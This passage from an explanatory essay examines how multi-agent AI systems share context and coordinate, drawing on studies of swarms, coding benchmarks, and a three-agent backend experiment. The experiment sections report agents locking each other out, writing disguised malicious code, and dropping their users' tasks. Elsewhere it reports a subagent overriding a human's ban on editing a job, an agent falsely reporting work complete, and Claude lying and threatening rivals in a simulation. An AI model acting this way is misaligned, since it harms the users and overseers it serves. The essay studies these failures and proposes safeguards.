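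The inequality also requires that M be written only from C. It doesn't apply when subagents search the web, as in Anthropic's research system, because their messages contain information that was never in the lead agent's context. A single agent could have run the same searches, as long as the results fit in its context.

Finally, the theorem covers information but not computation. A limited model often gets better answers from the same text if it reasons for longer or tries several times, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that exchanging messages is one way to do this extra computation. The inequality therefore can't show that one agent beats a debate when both use the same amount of computation.

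The argument also counts against a single agent that compacts its context, because the summary is a message written from C. After compaction, Summer Yue's inbox agent no longer matched the single agent described in the theorem.

### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require linking several facts. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Their closest match to a single agent is the sequential team, in which a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

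| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

Both kinds of system do hardly any reasoning at 100 tokens. The single agent leads from 500 tokens up, but at the largest budget its lead over the debate is so small that the two roughly match. The sequential team stays about four points behind the single agent. Its workers also reason in order, but each has to put its result into a message before the next can use it, so four points is a reasonable estimate of how much the handoffs lower the score on these questions. Budgets for the Gemini models were approximate, because their visible reasoning often stopped well short of the cap.

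The reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash shows some of these losses directly. The single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the correct answer in the same way on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right. On those 72, the team had usually considered about twice as many people, places and things, which helped it find answers that the single agent never reached.

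To test the other half of the theory, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to both systems. Both ran on Qwen3-30B with 1,000 thinking tokens. When 30% of the text's tokens were replaced with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Masking 70% of the tokens also reversed the order, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not. Both systems read the same damaged text, so the team made better use of the same information, perhaps because working in steps gave it more chances to discard nonsense. An ordinary crowded context is far less damaged than text with 70% noise. It is more like the text with irrelevant sentences, where the single agent stayed ahead.

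A fair comparison also has to count what agents read from each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate attempts by one model that would cost as much as a debate. With K agents, T rounds, and r as the fraction of an attempt's tokens that its output takes up,

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The KT term covers the calls themselves, and the other term covers reading the other agents' messages in every round after the first. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this debate used as many tokens as 22 separate attempts. It scored 0.567 on a set of exam questions, while a vote among 16 separate attempts scored 0.581 with fewer tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, so the debate's extra tokens brought no measurable gain in accuracy. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer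 for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

The audit of published studies suggests that a team's lead over a single model often disappears under equal conditions. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of those comparisons, the lead disappeared when the single model got several attempts and a vote. Six of the nine studies are themselves sceptical audits, so the proportion for the whole literature could well be different.

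### Four agents with different facts

In most of these tests, every agent got the whole question, so the agents had little to tell each other. Messages can add information only if the agents start with different facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this as a condition on the facts taken jointly, because a single fact may be useless alone. For example, if the question is whether three coins show an odd number of heads, an agent that has seen only one or two of them knows nothing about the answer, but three agents that each saw a different coin can determine it with certainty by pooling what they saw.

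Psychologists study this situation with a test called a hidden profile. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Anna. There are four equally good things about Ben, but each person knows only one, and each knows a different one. Everyone therefore prefers Anna by three points to one, but if they shared their facts, they would prefer Ben by four to three. According to a meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) cites, human groups in this situation spend much more time discussing facts everybody knows than facts only one member knows, and they find the right answer significantly less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

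*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains why the test suits language models. A single agent with all the facts can solve each task, so if a group fails, the failure comes from how its members shared and weighed the facts, not the difficulty of the decision. The group also can't succeed without sharing, because the facts any one agent holds favor the wrong answer.

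Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports such a test from August 2026. In 400 episodes per model, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. With Claude Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. With the other models, this happened only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts everyone shared favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts scored near 100% with every model.

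This is the clearest measurement of the value of shared context, because the decision and the facts stay the same and only the distribution of the facts changes. Splitting the facts lowered scores by more than 60 percentage points for most of the models, but by only about 15 for Mythos 5. These results seem to support Yan's prediction that models would get better at working together as they became more capable, though one model accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The test also favors the single agent as much as any test could, because a handful of facts fits easily into one context. The single agent would lose some of that advantage on a job too large for one context.

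The vote shows that a group failed but not how, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined the messages in a harder version with five agents and four candidates. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.925 when one agent had all the evidence. Groups that debated with split evidence scored 0.182, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. All five agents disclosed all their private information in only 6% of the tasks. Agents also rarely abandoned a wrong choice that their colleagues shared. When an agent and its four colleagues all favoured the wrong candidate, the agent switched 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the experiment replaced the colleagues' messages with messages about other tasks. Groups that received these irrelevant messages scored 0.248, slightly better than groups that had a real discussion.

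An agent that gave more weight to a lone colleague's report would do better in the hidden-profile groups but worse when that colleague was lying. Anthropic also tested the second situation, by having an agent make decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

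## Many agents writing one program

Agents that write one program together have to share facts and also make their parts fit together. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. All the agents in a swarm ran on the same model. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. Any agent could propose changes to any file, so the experiment mostly shows what happens when there is no single writer.

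The agents prepared each pull request, a proposed set of changes to the program, on a separate copy. To merge a pull request, the version-tracking program Git compares both the agent's copy and the current main version with the version they came from. Git combines the two sets of changes if they affect different lines. Otherwise, it reports a conflict, and somebody has to decide what to keep. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that reached the main version by the end of the run.

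A swarm could get a high merge rate if every agent simply kept to its own files, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. Let w be the share of a file that an agent wrote itself. The rest, 1 − w, is the work of others, and the agent's score is the average of 1 − w over all files, weighted by w:

S = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent scores 0.18 if it wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, 0.9 if it wrote 10% of each of several files, and zero if it never worked on a shared file.

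With 80 agents, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, about one per agent per hour. Most never reached the main version because agents had edited the same files and abandoned the conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but their agents avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code, though that amount was high only compared with the other models.

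Anthropic's manual for teams of Claude Code sessions recommends keeping to separate files, so doing so isn't a fault in itself. The code-sharing score also doesn't measure dependence between files, so two agents whose files constantly call each other's functions could both score zero. The merge rate counts any merged change as a success, even a bad one. All the swarms produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players.

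Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams (such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing), and the third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad with all three. The published merge rates are averages over the three prompts, so readers can't tell from them whether swarms with a chief executive had fewer conflicts.

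### Two agents and two features

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, measured how much worse agents perform when two split the work than when one does it all. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries, and each task consists of two features to add to the same program. Either a single agent adds both features, or two agents take one each, working on separate copies and exchanging messages that appear in the recipient's next prompt. The test program then merges the two agents' changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features, so every task can be solved. They also trained a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation.

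GPT-5 completed 48% of the tasks alone and 28% in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 47% alone and 26% in pairs. An agent working alone is the only writer and also sees all its own decisions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from missing context and how much from having two writers.

In a revised version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked only at tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half of these in pairs, so the difficulty of the programming doesn't explain the loss. Dividing the work isn't enough to explain it either, because pairs of human developers under the same constraints solved nine tasks in ten, while the agents solved three in ten.

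On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent built its own feature, as in the main test, larger teams also had more features to get right. But if every feature had the same independent chance of working, a 68.6% success rate with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual fall was steeper, though 46 tasks are too few to estimate by how much.

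The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. For most models, the messages reduced merge conflicts, but success rates with and without them were statistically indistinguishable. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still build code that did not work together. Of the failure labels GPT-5 assigned, 29.7% were for incompatible designs in files that could merge cleanly, and another 33.2% were for both agents building the same thing.

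The researchers also read 50 failed runs themselves to look for causes. The most common, at 42%, was that an agent had been told clearly what its partner was doing and carried on as if that work did not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section header along with the first agent's code would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both. Broken commitments accounted for another 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it complete, but the merged program did not contain it. Its partner couldn't have found out earlier, because each agent could see only its own copy of the code.

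Successful pairs tended to make specific promises that left little to interpret. In one pair, an agent said it would leave lines 68 to 84 alone and insert its function after them. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should also paste the exact form of a new function into their messages, so that the partner knows exactly what to build on.

### A clean merge and a broken program

Line numbers can keep two agents from making conflicting edits within a file, but they don't stop a change to that file from breaking code that depends on it elsewhere. Suppose a calendar program has a function, remind(user, hours), in reminders.py. Agent A has to let users choose between email and text messages, so it adds a required input, changing the function to remind(user, hours, channel). It searches the program for calls to the function, finds four, updates them and runs the tests, which pass.

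Agent B, meanwhile, has read the old version of the function. It writes a new file, meetings.py, that calls remind(ana, 2), and its tests pass too. The two agents edited different files, so Git merges their work without a conflict. When the program reaches B's call, it stops with an error because the call supplies two inputs and the function now needs three.

A similar mistake that raised no error would do more harm. If A had changed the second input from hours to minutes, B's call would still run, but Ana would get her reminder after two minutes instead of two hours.

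Engineers have several tools for coordinating writers, and they differ in how they handle the two versions.

| Tool | Missing input | Hours changed to minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Locks on files being written | Misses it | Misses it |
| Locks on everything read or written | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Separate branches, merged by line | Misses it | Misses it |
| Version check on files being written | Misses it | Misses it |
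| Version check on everything read or written | Catches it | Catches it |
| Tests on the merged program | Catches it if a test runs B's call | Catches it only if a test checks the timing |
| Undoable transactions | Miss it, but allow repair | Miss it, but allow repair |

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of something until the agent releases it. Locking only the files being written doesn't help here, because A and B write different files. Under a stricter scheme called two-phase locking, an agent also locks whatever it reads and keeps all its locks until it finishes. A then can't change the function while B is relying on it. But A has searched the whole program for callers, so B can't add a new caller while A is relying on that search. Each waits for the other, which is called a deadlock, and the system has to stop one of the agents and undo its work.

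In the example, each agent works on a separate branch, with its own copy of the program. Separate branches keep one agent's unfinished work from interfering with another's, but a line-by-line merge doesn't test whether the combined program works. *Parallel subagents*, a UT Austin lecture, lists the idea that separate copies eliminate coordination conflicts as a common misunderstanding.

The version check that would have saved the lamp shop also works here if it covers everything an agent has read, including search results. If A finishes first, the check rejects B's work because B read an outdated version of reminders.py. B then has to reread the file and notice what changed. If B finishes first, the check has to reject A's work because A's search for callers is out of date, even though none of the four files it found has changed. A system that tracks only individual files would let A's change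 through.

To make a transaction reversible, the system records how to undo each write before making it. This limits the damage once a test or a person finds a problem, but it doesn't detect problems itself.

Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, recommends settling the form of such a function before the parallel work starts, assigning it to one task, and having both agents build against the same test of how it should behave. If the form isn't settled, the agent that needs the function should wait. Hall also points out that separate branches don't isolate a database or test account that the agents share.

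In CooperBench, only 1.3% of the failure labels are for agents building against an outdated interface, as B did. Incompatible designs in general are much more common, and many don't come from a single changed line that a version check could detect.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case much like the reminder example on a live cluster, a group of machines running several services. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software, while another was making a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version just before the repair and used it for the copy. The first agent had already listed the services to fix, so its list didn't include the copy. Both agents reported success. The first agent's final check displayed the copy, but the agent judged it outside its task. The two agents had changed separate things, so giving each its own area to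 write in wouldn't have helped.

The strict tools can be slow and use many tokens when applied to agents, because an agent may reason for minutes between reading something and acting on it. Lyu and colleagues compared them on ten workloads with frequent conflicts. Agents without coordination produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. Two-phase locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as having the agents take turns. Version checks ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, since a rejected agent had to redo all its work.

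Their own system, CoAgent, uses the model's ability to judge whether a change matters. It fixes the order in which the agents' work should appear to have happened, then lets them run at the same time. If something an agent has read changes, the system notifies the agent, which redoes only the affected steps. The system itself reverses and reapplies any writes that happened in the wrong order. In the calendar program, B would learn that remind had changed and would correct one line. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents taking turns, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% of their correctness. The protection depends on the agent's judgement, though, and in one test with an inexpensive model, a notified agent misjudged whether the change was relevant in 5% of trials.

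Simple isolation can also help. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a system of coding agents that uses separate copies and checks the work when merging. CAID scored 63.3% with the separate copies and 55.5% without them, compared with 57.2% for a single agent.

### A browser and a compiler

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, the maker of the code editor, used such tools on much larger projects. At first all the agents had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without acquiring the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

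Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check, which was simpler and more robust. But neither mechanism could assign hard tasks. With nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and the project went on for long periods without progress.

The next design divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with other workers, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. In this design, hundreds of workers wrote a web browser with more than a million lines of code in about a week, adding to the same branch with few conflicts. In another run, agents replaced the framework underneath Cursor's own interface, but this took over three weeks and the result still needed careful review.

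The million-line count doesn't show how well the browser works. Cursor also changed several things at once, so it isn't clear whether the planners, the narrower tasks or the judge made the difference. The single authority over tasks seems to have helped. Cursor had also given an integrator agent sole authority over merging, to control quality and resolve conflicts, but this didn't help because the agent became a bottleneck and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. The company also used more than one model, since it found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which was trained specifically for coding.

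Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the software around them. Anthropic's prompts made little difference to the games, but there were only three of them, and Cursor developed its prompts through long experimentation.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project at Anthropic with no managing agent. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents resolved them. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor.

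The work went smoothly while hundreds of independent tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Each agent then worked on compiling a different small project. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Running sixteen agents was no more useful than running one.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selection contained no bug. If it failed, the test could switch more of those files to GCC until it had narrowed down the bug's location. Different agents got different selections, so they found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled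 together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

A person redesigned the task to need less coordination, so the agents did not have to get better at coordinating. The compiler was also unusually easy to check, because there were existing test suites and a working compiler to compare it against. Anthropic's fantasy games had no equivalent test of whether they were fun or even playable, which may explain some of the difference in results.

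Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that new changes had to pass, but still could not remove several of the compiler's limitations because fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The finished compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was nevertheless generally impressed with the compiler's code.

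### 266 flaws and one proof

Large swarms have done best on work where one agent's failure does little damage to the others. In the same August 2026 study, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents had the same prompt, separate virtual machines and a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

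The swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000. But the independent agents had to stay within the core code, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Anthropic judged that within the core code, the two groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

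So the swarm's main advantage may have been its freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. Coordination probably helped too. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw, and Anthropic expects this approach to beat uncoordinated searching in future. A fairer test would let the independent agents search everywhere too, with the same number of tokens as the swarm.

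Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. But the swarm found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found only 9 that the swarm missed. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

The work of finding flaws is easy to divide, like web research, because the findings rarely have to fit together and each report can go to the arbiter separately. The arbiter gives the swarm a single authority over what counts as a finding, but the total of 266 depends on that agent's judgement.

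The largest swarm so far worked on mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Some of the most important coordination came from people.

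According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups and let them exchange messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. The agents were also working on several other famous problems. After nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to solve a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on.

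OpenAI also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. This gave the groups a limited form of shared context, since they received selected results but not one another's full histories. The group that found the proof was one of those that had received these insights. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

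The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or about 48,000 tokens per message, so on average they did a lot of work between messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

Unlike work on a browser, the search could be split into independent attempts. The groups could try contradictory approaches at the same time, and only one had to succeed. A failed attempt used tokens but left nothing for anyone else to repair. The steps of the final proof did have to fit together exactly, but the assumptions and conclusion of a mathematical statement are precise, so it leaves much less unspecified than a request for a bird and some pipes.

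After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra translated it into the language of Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. The translation and checking took another 17 hours. The check shows that the agents' answer is right, but it doesn't show how they found it. Measuring what the messages added would require a second run with the same model, budget and hints, in which the agents worked alone.

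## Three agents given incompatible instructions

The contradictory approaches in the Navier–Stokes search did not interfere with each other. In another experiment from the August 2026 study, Anthropic gave three agents contradictory instructions for rewriting the same backend, the part of an application that runs on the server. The backend was written in Python, and one agent had to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript.

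The three agents in each run were instances of the same model running in Claude Code. Each had its own virtual machine, and all of them could change a fourth machine that held the backend. None knew at first that the others existed. They had no shared context, no single writer and no single authority. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

### From interference to sabotage

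With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. For example, suppose the Rust agent installs its version, and the Go agent, which doesn't know about the Rust agent, installs its own on top. The Rust agent finds its work gone and restores it, which removes the Go agent's work. Each agent is only following its instruction, but to each it looks as if an opponent is undoing its work. If one of them then attacks the other's version to defend its own, it really is obstructing the other on purpose.

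The agents blocked one another's access, interfered with one another's running programs and wrote malicious software, some of it disguised as another agent's. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and noted that this might harm real colleagues. It weighed that risk against an endless struggle that would leave the server unusable. The other accounts on a company's server could belong to people.

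Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most runs settled within two hours.

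Anthropic suspects that the difference depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. In the runs that went better, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many of them then left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and it had behaved badly.

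### Truces that left users with nothing

The 98% figure is based on how runs ended, so it includes some in which an agent first took control by force. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, later reversed the lockout and then agreed to a truce. Anthropic says Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict productively, and warns that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action faster. On a live server, a lockout may cause damage before anyone reverses it.

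In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the best-performing version. In one of these runs, the Rust agent expected to win. In its reasoning, it described the proposal as self-serving but principled, and warned against appearing to pick favourable measures. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the conversions their users had asked for.

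*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, an essay on the experiment, argues that the truce worked but the delegation failed, because the agents made a deal under which two of the three users lost their task. Comparing the endings supports this.

| How the run ended | What happened to the three requests |
|---|---|
| Force | One could go ahead, and the winning agent blocked the other two |
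| Passivity | One could go ahead, and the other two agents gave up |
| Truce by contest | One went ahead, and the other two agents gave up |
| Truce by standing down and asking a human | All three waited for a decision |
| No settlement | None was secure |

For the users, a contest produces much the same result as passivity. It does less damage than force and gives a reason for the choice of language, but the reason may be irrelevant. A user might want Go because the whole team knows it, and a speed test doesn't measure that. An agent could reasonably have run the comparison and sent the results to all three users, but it had no right to treat the results as binding on them.

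### A contradiction above the agents

Two things went wrong in this experiment. One was a contradiction the researchers created when they assigned the tasks. They told one agent to write the backend in Rust, another to write it in Go and the third to write it in TypeScript, so the finished backend could satisfy at most one instruction. Even if each agent planned well, remembered everything and acted consistently with its instruction, two users would still be disappointed. Better agents couldn't fix this, just as better subagents couldn't reconcile an order to cut server costs with an order to keep spare capacity.

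The other problem was the escalation, which the agents could have avoided. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy new shoes, which has unstated limits on size and price. A request to convert a backend has unstated limits too, and hardly any user would want the agent to disable a colleague's account along the way. The newer models improved mainly at avoiding escalation. The instructions conflicted just as completely in the 118 runs that ended in a truce as in the runs that never settled.

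Shared context would help with the escalation. If every agent had read all three instructions at the start, none would have had reason to mistake the others for saboteurs. Rerunning the experiment with that one change would show how much of the fighting came from this mistake. But the agents would still have no way to choose a language, even knowing that they disagreed.

The version check that saved the lamp shop wouldn't settle which language to use either. After the Rust agent finishes, the Go agent rereads the server, finds a backend in Rust and converts it to Go. The backend ends up in whichever language was installed last. Each agent has still worked from the current version, and the agents could have reached the same outcome by taking turns, so it passes the database researchers' test.

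The instructions may also conflict less than they seem to. Perhaps one user wanted to learn whether Rust would be faster and would have been happy with a separate copy. In that case, three servers would satisfy everyone. Only the users know this, so it is practical to ask them before looking for a rule to choose among their instructions.

### Asking a human

Of the remedies, only a human decision can change the instructions themselves, and it must come from someone entitled to decide for all three users. That may be their manager if they belong to one team, or the server's owner if they work for different companies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, notes that an agent may answer to its developer, the organisation deploying it, an operator and an end user. It says that resolving conflicts between them involves choosing whose interests take precedence, which is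 a matter of governance as well as technology.

The survey also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people legitimately in charge of it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. When the Go agent gave up its task because it had lost the contest, it deferred to an arrangement with its peers and bypassed its own user. It would have been more corrigible if it had stopped work and reported the dispute.

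Agents that would each ask a human when working alone may not do so in a group. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study an agent with three choices: act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or refuse. The agent is unsure how much good its action would do, and its estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human sees the true value but sometimes chooses wrongly, more often the larger β is. The agent prefers to wait, or is at least indifferent, exactly when

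|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is very unsure (large σ) can gain a lot from the human's knowledge. An agent that is confident, or thinks the human is unreliable, has less reason to wait. If μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2, so the agent waits.

Suppose there is a second, identical agent, and the two actions together are worth 1.5 more than the sum of their separate values. If the second agent acts, the first agent's action adds 2.5 on average, which is above the limit, so the first agent acts without asking. The same reasoning applies to the second agent. Both acting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent expects to do better by changing only its own choice. But either agent would have waited if the other had been switched off. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the values of the two actions add up, and show that it can in several cases where they don't.

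The theorem doesn't explain the sabotage, because all the agents in this model benefit from the same outcomes and the three on Anthropic's server did not. It does show that testing each agent's willingness to wait is not enough, even when their goals agree. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), analyses a game with an adversary, in which a defending agent can always ask a human for supervision. Whether the agent asks depends on its beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is.

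A developer can avoid relying on those beliefs by having the surrounding program stop the work. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends halting automatically when instructions conflict or agents repeatedly overwrite each other, and returning the decision to a person. In the migration, a program could have detected the backend changing language several times in an hour without needing to interpret the dispute. An automatic halt is also useful because agents act quickly. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler points out that agents can make thousands of decisions before a security team notices anything unusual.

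### Rules of precedence

A rule of precedence settles conflicts without a human having to consider each one. The company could decide that the server owner's instruction overrides everyone else's, or that the earliest instruction stands until somebody withdraws it. The rule has to rank every pair of instructions that might conflict. Ranking users above tool results, for example, doesn't settle a conflict among three users of equal rank. Letting the latest instruction win does settle it, but gives each user a reason to repeat their request whenever somebody else issues a newer one.

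Even a single user's instructions can need such a rule. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of the morning's emails without senders' names, for privacy, and later asks who sent the message about the deadline. The agent can answer under a rule that favours the latest instruction but not under one that favours standing privacy instructions, and either result could be what the user meant.

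Writing the rule into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios containing up to five mutually exclusive instructions, varying only how the instructions reached the model. When two conflicting lines appeared in one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. That fell to between 23% and 63% when the lines came in separate messages. Every Qwen model usually followed later lines over a policy placed first, in the system message, while gpt-oss usually followed the policy when it acted. A developer who tests a rule on one model therefore can't assume that it will hold on another, or after moving it to a different part of the prompt.

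These were conflicts within one model's context. On Anthropic's server, each agent had only one of the three instructions, so even a perfectly obedient model would have had no other instruction to rank it against. A component that receives all the instructions, such as the program that assigns tasks or a manager agent, would have to apply any precedence rule.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a case from the company's internal use in which it should have been obvious whose instruction took precedence. A human had told the agents not to edit a running job, and both a supervisor agent and its subagent had acknowledged this. The subagent nevertheless cited the supervisor's instruction as approval to edit the job. The rule that a human outranks a supervising agent resolves the conflict, but it prevents the edit only if the subagent applies it or the program makes the job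 read-only.

### Ownership and negotiation

Ownership works through access rights. Whoever owns the server gives one agent permission to change it, and the other two can only propose changes. Having a single writer stops the agents from overriding one another's changes, regardless of what they believe about one another. The other two agents' first attempts to install anything fail, and they can tell their users why, so the users learn of the conflict in minutes.

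Fowler and the other security specialists quoted by TechRadar favour narrow permissions and human approval for sensitive actions. Some of them run companies that sell security products, but the advice is standard and doesn't depend on this experiment. Removing the agents' control over one another's accounts, which went far beyond ordinary permission to install software, would at least have prevented lockouts. But all three tasks required permission to change the backend, so the owner would still have to compare the requests and choose between them. Approving each one separately would recreate the experiment's conflict.

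Negotiation is reasonable if the users have authorised it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and any other instructions, and the volunteers knew they would have to carry out the exchanges their agents agreed. An agent told to sell a bicycle for at least $60 can accept $65 and refuse $50 without consulting anyone. The Go agent had no such limit to work from, because nobody had told it what its user would accept in place of a backend in Go.

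Such agents could still negotiate steps that leave the users' choices open. They could agree to stop, restore the working Python version and send all three users the same description of the conflict. The best truces in the experiment came close to this.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish tasks, subtler mistakes in their instructions could lead to conflict. Training them to yield more readily to other agents, however, could make them easier to draw into collusion. Training given for other purposes also seems to affect how an agent behaves in a dispute. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to protect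 the model from hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

### How far the result carries

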